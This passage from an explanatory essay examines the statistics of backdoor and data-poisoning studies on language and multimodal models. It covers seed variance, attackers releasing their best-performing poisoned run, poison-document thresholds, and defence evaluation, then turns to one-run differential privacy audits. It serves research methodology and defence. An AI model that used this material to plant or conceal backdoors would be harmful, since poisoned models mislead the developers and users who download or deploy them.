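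Testing ten models on 1,000 prompts each gives 10,000 outputs. If eight models always obey the trigger and the other two never do, treating these outputs as independent would give an interval of ±0.8 points around 80%. That interval is far too narrow, because testing more prompts only confirms which eight models have the backdoor. Estimating $\pi$, the probability that a poisoned training run produces a working backdoor, to within 5 points would take about 250 training runs. A developer testing a defence against poisoning has the same difficulty, since ten runs without a working backdoor still leave a 95% upper bound of 26% on the attacker's chance of success.

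Some attackers train models themselves and publish them for others to download. They can train several and release the one with the best backdoor. If each run has an 80% chance of producing a working backdoor, three runs would produce at least one 99% of the time. Variation between seeds therefore gives the victim little protection, although the attacker needs some more computing time.

### A thousand outputs from one poisoned model

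*Token by Token, Compromised*, the 2026 study that omitted error bars because each rate came from 1,000 outputs, covers both kinds of attacker. The targeted models generate text and images together, and an attack succeeds if the trigger makes both carry the attacker's message. On one model, JanusPro, poisoned data achieved this in 90.3%, 78.8% and 20.3% of outputs in three scenarios. The abstract reports the average, 63.1%.

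The trigger worked on this model 90.3% of the time, with a 95% interval of 88% to 92%. This is strong evidence that the model has a backdoor, and a good estimate of how often the trigger works. It also shows that such an attack is possible. But the interval doesn't measure how often the same poisoned data would produce a backdoor if a developer trained again.

The experimenters did not repeat the training because of its cost. Instead, they cited consistent results across models and scenarios, and a human evaluation with 48,000 ratings. The human evaluation tests only the judge. The consistency is more relevant, because each combination of model and scenario needed its own training run. In the part of the study that measured images alone, all 24 poisoned models produced the target in at least a quarter of triggered outputs. The attack therefore doesn't seem to depend on one lucky seed, although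 these runs can't separate the effect of the seed from that of the scenario.

They also allow a rough check on the paper's reported finding that triggers made from unusual characters were slightly stronger than those made from common words. The average success rates were 57.8% and 52.5% over 12 matched pairs of models. With 12,000 outputs on each side, the gap is about eight standard errors if every output counts as an independent test. If each pair of models counts as one observation, the standard error is 2.6 points and the gap is only about two standard errors (p ≈ 0.07). The unusual characters did better in six pairs and worse in the other six.

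### Poisoning studies that repeat the training

Other researchers have repeated the training, and their spreads range from less than half a point to more than 30 points.

In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers with four backdoor attacks, using five seeds for each. For three attacks, the success rate varied by less than 0.5 points. For the fourth, WaNet, it ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%. Their main results, from one run per setting, give WaNet a success rate of 98.5%. With 10,000 test images, the usual interval around that figure would be about ±0.2 points, which doesn't account for the variation between seeds. However, WaNet's attacker also controls the training and could discard a weak run.

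Two other attacks had 15 runs each, spread over three target labels. All 15 runs of one attack reached a success rate of at least 80%. For the other, Adap-Patch, 13 of the 15 runs did, and the weakest reached 71.5%. If the target label makes no difference, the Clopper–Pearson interval for the chance that an Adap-Patch run reaches 80% is 60% to 98%.

Repeated training is possible even for fairly large language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025) trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using three seeds for each of 24 set-ups. They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor at every model size, but 100 were not. Eight of the set-ups, or 24 models, used 250 documents. If all 24 attacks succeeded and the set-ups had the same chance of success, the 95% lower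 bound on that chance is 88%.

Their graphs show the lowest and highest result of the three runs. This range is not a 95% interval, because a fourth independent run would have a 50% chance of falling outside it. For their experiments on fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, they highlight the median of five runs. The median would still look successful if two of the five runs had failed completely, but their graphs also show the individual runs.

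Results can vary more between seeds when an attack is weaker, so weaker attacks have a greater need for repeated runs. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested backdoors in small add-ons that change a language model's behaviour, using three seeds for each amount of poisoned data. The standard deviation was 14 to 22 points where the average success rate was between 46% and 69%, but only 2 to 6 points where the average was above 90%.

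That paper attributes much of the variation to which examples happened to be poisoned. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for poisoning language models, gives the same explanation for its less stable results. Over three random selections of data, the median standard error was 5.1 points. If this is the standard error of a three-run average, the standard deviation was about 9 points, and in a few settings it reached 16. An attacker can try several selections on a private copy and keep the best, but can't choose the victim's seed. A study should therefore report the variation from data selection and the variation from the seed separately if it can.

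The victim also chooses the training settings. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes an experiment with 72 poisoned language models, covering two training seeds and two learning rates, which set the size of each training step. The learning rate determined whether the attack succeeded. If the attacker doesn't know the victim's settings, the spread across seeds at one learning rate understates the uncertainty about whether the attack will succeed.

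These spreads help in judging a defence in *Token by Token, Compromised* that changes how the model trains on image-text pairs. In three scenarios, the defence reduced the joint success rate from 48.4% to 0%, from 57.2% to 2.4% and from 28.3% to 7.8%. If the standard deviation across runs were 16 points, the standard error of each difference would be about 23 points. The smallest reduction, 20.5 points, could then easily be due to chance, and even the largest would be only 2.4 standard errors. All three rates fell, so the defence probably works, but three more runs of each version would be better evidence than thousands more outputs.

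### Differential privacy

Privacy is another security property that can belong to the training process. A model may memorise parts of its training data, and an attacker may be able to tell whether a particular person's record was in it. Differential privacy limits what an attacker can learn in this way. A randomised training algorithm $M$ has $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differential privacy if, for any two data sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one person's data, and for any set $S$ of possible outcomes,

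$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta.$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions, often 0.00001. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 and $\delta$ is negligible, an outcome that has a 10% chance when someone's data is left out of training has at most a 27% chance when it is included. The outcome could be anything an attacker might look for, such as the model being unusually confident about that person's record.

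The definition of differential privacy takes the worst case over data sets and outcomes, but its probabilities are over the training algorithm's randomness. The single trained model that an attacker sees therefore has no $\varepsilon$.

The standard algorithm, DP-SGD, limits how much each example can influence a training step and adds random noise to every step. A proof gives an upper bound on $\varepsilon$. This bound can be looser than necessary, and the proof doesn't apply if the program contains a bug. An audit attacks the algorithm and uses the results to calculate a lower bound on $\varepsilon$. If the lower bound exceeds the proven upper bound, something is probably wrong with the proof or the program.

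### Audits with many training runs

The direct way to audit an algorithm is to compare what it does with and without one example, known as a canary. The auditor trains many models on each version of the data and uses a fixed rule to flag the models that seem to have seen the canary. Let $h$ be the probability of flagging a model trained with the canary, and let $f$ be the probability of flagging one trained without it. Applying the definition to the flagged models gives

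$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{h-\delta}{f}.$$

The auditor only has estimates of these probabilities, so a valid bound uses a lower confidence limit for $h$ and an upper one for $f$. The sample size is the number of trained models, as in the poisoning example.

*Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022) used this method on a training scheme with a claimed $\varepsilon$ of 0.21. The auditors trained 100,000 models to recognise handwritten digits with the canary and 100,000 without it. Their rule flagged 4,922 of the models trained with the canary and 174 of the others, a ratio of about 28. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.21 allows a ratio of only about 1.23, so the official program did not provide the claimed privacy. The auditors note that 1,000 models would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence, but training even that many copies of a large model is impractical.

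### The one-run audit

Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, replaced the many runs with many canaries:

1. Choose $m$ canaries and toss a fair coin for each one to decide whether to include it in the training data. All other examples stay in.
2. Train one model.
3. Give each canary a score for how strongly the model seems to have learned from it, for example by how much training reduced the model's error on it.
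4. Guess that the canaries with the highest scores were included and those with the lowest were excluded. Make $r$ guesses in total and skip the canaries in between.
5. Count the correct guesses, $v$, and calculate the lower bound on $\varepsilon$.

When $\delta$ is zero, the calculation follows from the definition. Before training, each canary is equally likely to be in or out. Seeing the model can change these odds by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$, so a guess is right with probability at most $e^\varepsilon/(e^\varepsilon+1)$. This limit applies to each coin toss even if the auditor already knows the results of the others. The chance of getting $v$ or more guesses right is therefore no higher than if each guess were independently correct with that probability. The 95% lower bound is the $\varepsilon$ that solves

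$$\Pr\left[\mathrm{Binomial}\left(r,\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}\right)\ge v\right]=0.05.$$

For example, 75 correct guesses out of 100 give a lower bound of 0.70, and 750 out of 1,000 give 0.98. As the number of guesses grows at the same accuracy, the bound approaches $\ln 3$, about 1.10.

The method requires independent coin tosses, guesses that don't use the results of those tosses, and a number of guesses fixed in advance. A positive $\delta$ adds a correction to the probability. The method doesn't require the canaries' scores to be independent, which is essential because they all come from one model. Earlier audits that tested many examples in one run had to assume independence. Here the 95% refers to repetitions of the whole audit, including the coin tosses and the training, so at most 5% of audits would give a bound above the true $\varepsilon$.

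Steinke and colleagues audited CIFAR-10 classifiers with 5,000 canaries. The auditor had access to every training step and could insert artificial updates. The table also converts each $\varepsilon$ into the highest expected accuracy of a guess, ignoring $\delta$.

| Proven upper bound on ε | Accuracy it allows | Lower bound from one run | Accuracy it corresponds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.7 | 67% |
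| 2 | 88% | 1.2 | 77% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 1.8 | 86% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 3.5 | 97% |

They tried several numbers of guesses and reported the highest bound, which they acknowledged reduces the confidence level. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, found the same problem in many audits, including some with many runs. Without a correction, the audits they re-analysed exceeded the proven upper bound up to four times as often as their stated confidence level implied. Valid methods gave lower bounds 5% to 93% smaller than those originally reported. The remedies resemble those for choosing the best seed. An auditor can choose the number of guesses on half of the canaries and calculate the bound on the other half, or test every option at a stricter confidence level.

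### Leaks that one run can miss

A valid lower bound can be far below the true $\varepsilon$. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, prove that a many-run audit with the best canary and attack gets arbitrarily close to the true value as the number of runs grows. A one-run audit may not, even with unlimited canaries. They illustrate the reasons with three deliberately bad algorithms, all of which have an infinite $\varepsilon$:

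- One algorithm publishes a single record chosen at random. The auditor learns everything about that person but has to guess about everyone else.
- Another publishes the whole data set with a small probability $p$ and otherwise publishes nothing. The auditor's expected accuracy is $\tfrac12+\tfrac p2$, or 50.5% if $p$ is 1%.
- The last publishes only whether the number of ones in a list of zeros and ones is odd or even. Someone who knew all the other entries could work out the missing one, but the auditor has randomised them all and can't do better than chance.

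The algorithm that occasionally publishes everything most closely resembles the training-seed problem. If the probability $p$ that it does so is 1%, a single run will miss the leak 99% of the time, however many canaries it contains. The resulting bound is near zero, which is true but gives no warning of the leak. Keinan and colleagues note that any audit with a limited number of runs has this weakness.

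For real training, they consider interference between canaries the main obstacle and propose an adaptive version of the audit to reduce it. Steinke and colleagues identify another source of looseness. Their bound has to allow for algorithms that, on rare occasions, leak all the canaries together, and this magnifies the effect of $\delta$. In an idealised test with 100,000 canaries and a true $\varepsilon$ of 4.38, their best lower bound on $\varepsilon$ was 2.675.

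Later work has narrowed the gap. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025) uses a more detailed description of privacy than a single pair of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, and reports tight bounds without trading off the number of guesses against their accuracy. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) aims to improve the guesses, while *Detectability without Interference* (2026) designs canaries that are easy to detect and interfere less with each other. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) treats the audit as sending messages over a noisy channel and works out when one run can be enough.

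Many-run audits can be loose too, particularly if the auditor sees only the final model. *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024) tested models with a theoretical $\varepsilon$ of 10 on two data sets. It obtained estimates of 7.21 and 6.95 when training on 1,000 records, and 6.48 and 4.96 when training on the full data sets. Even these estimates may be too high, since Dorseuil and colleagues, who include Annamalai, list this audit among those that chose the best threshold afterwards without correcting for that choice.

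### Many random trials in one training run

The one-run audit is an exception to the reviewer's rule that one training run can't support a claim about a method. It works because the run contains thousands of independent coin tosses, each of which tests the claimed property. If the claim is true, there is a limit on how well anyone can guess each toss, whatever the results of the others, so the bound remains valid even though all the canaries share one seed.

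A robustness test with 10,000 images also contains many trials, but only the image varies between them, because the developer drew the seed once. A recipe's average robust accuracy of 52% does not limit how far one seed can raise or lower the results for all the images together, and these shared shifts were large in Le and Cao's digit networks.

The same applies to 1,000 prompts on one poisoned model. A researcher could plant many harmless test triggers in a single run, using a coin toss to decide whether to include each one, and measure what share of the planted triggers worked in that run. But unless a guarantee limits how much the triggers' results depend on the shared seed, the researcher would have to train again to learn how much that share varies between runs.
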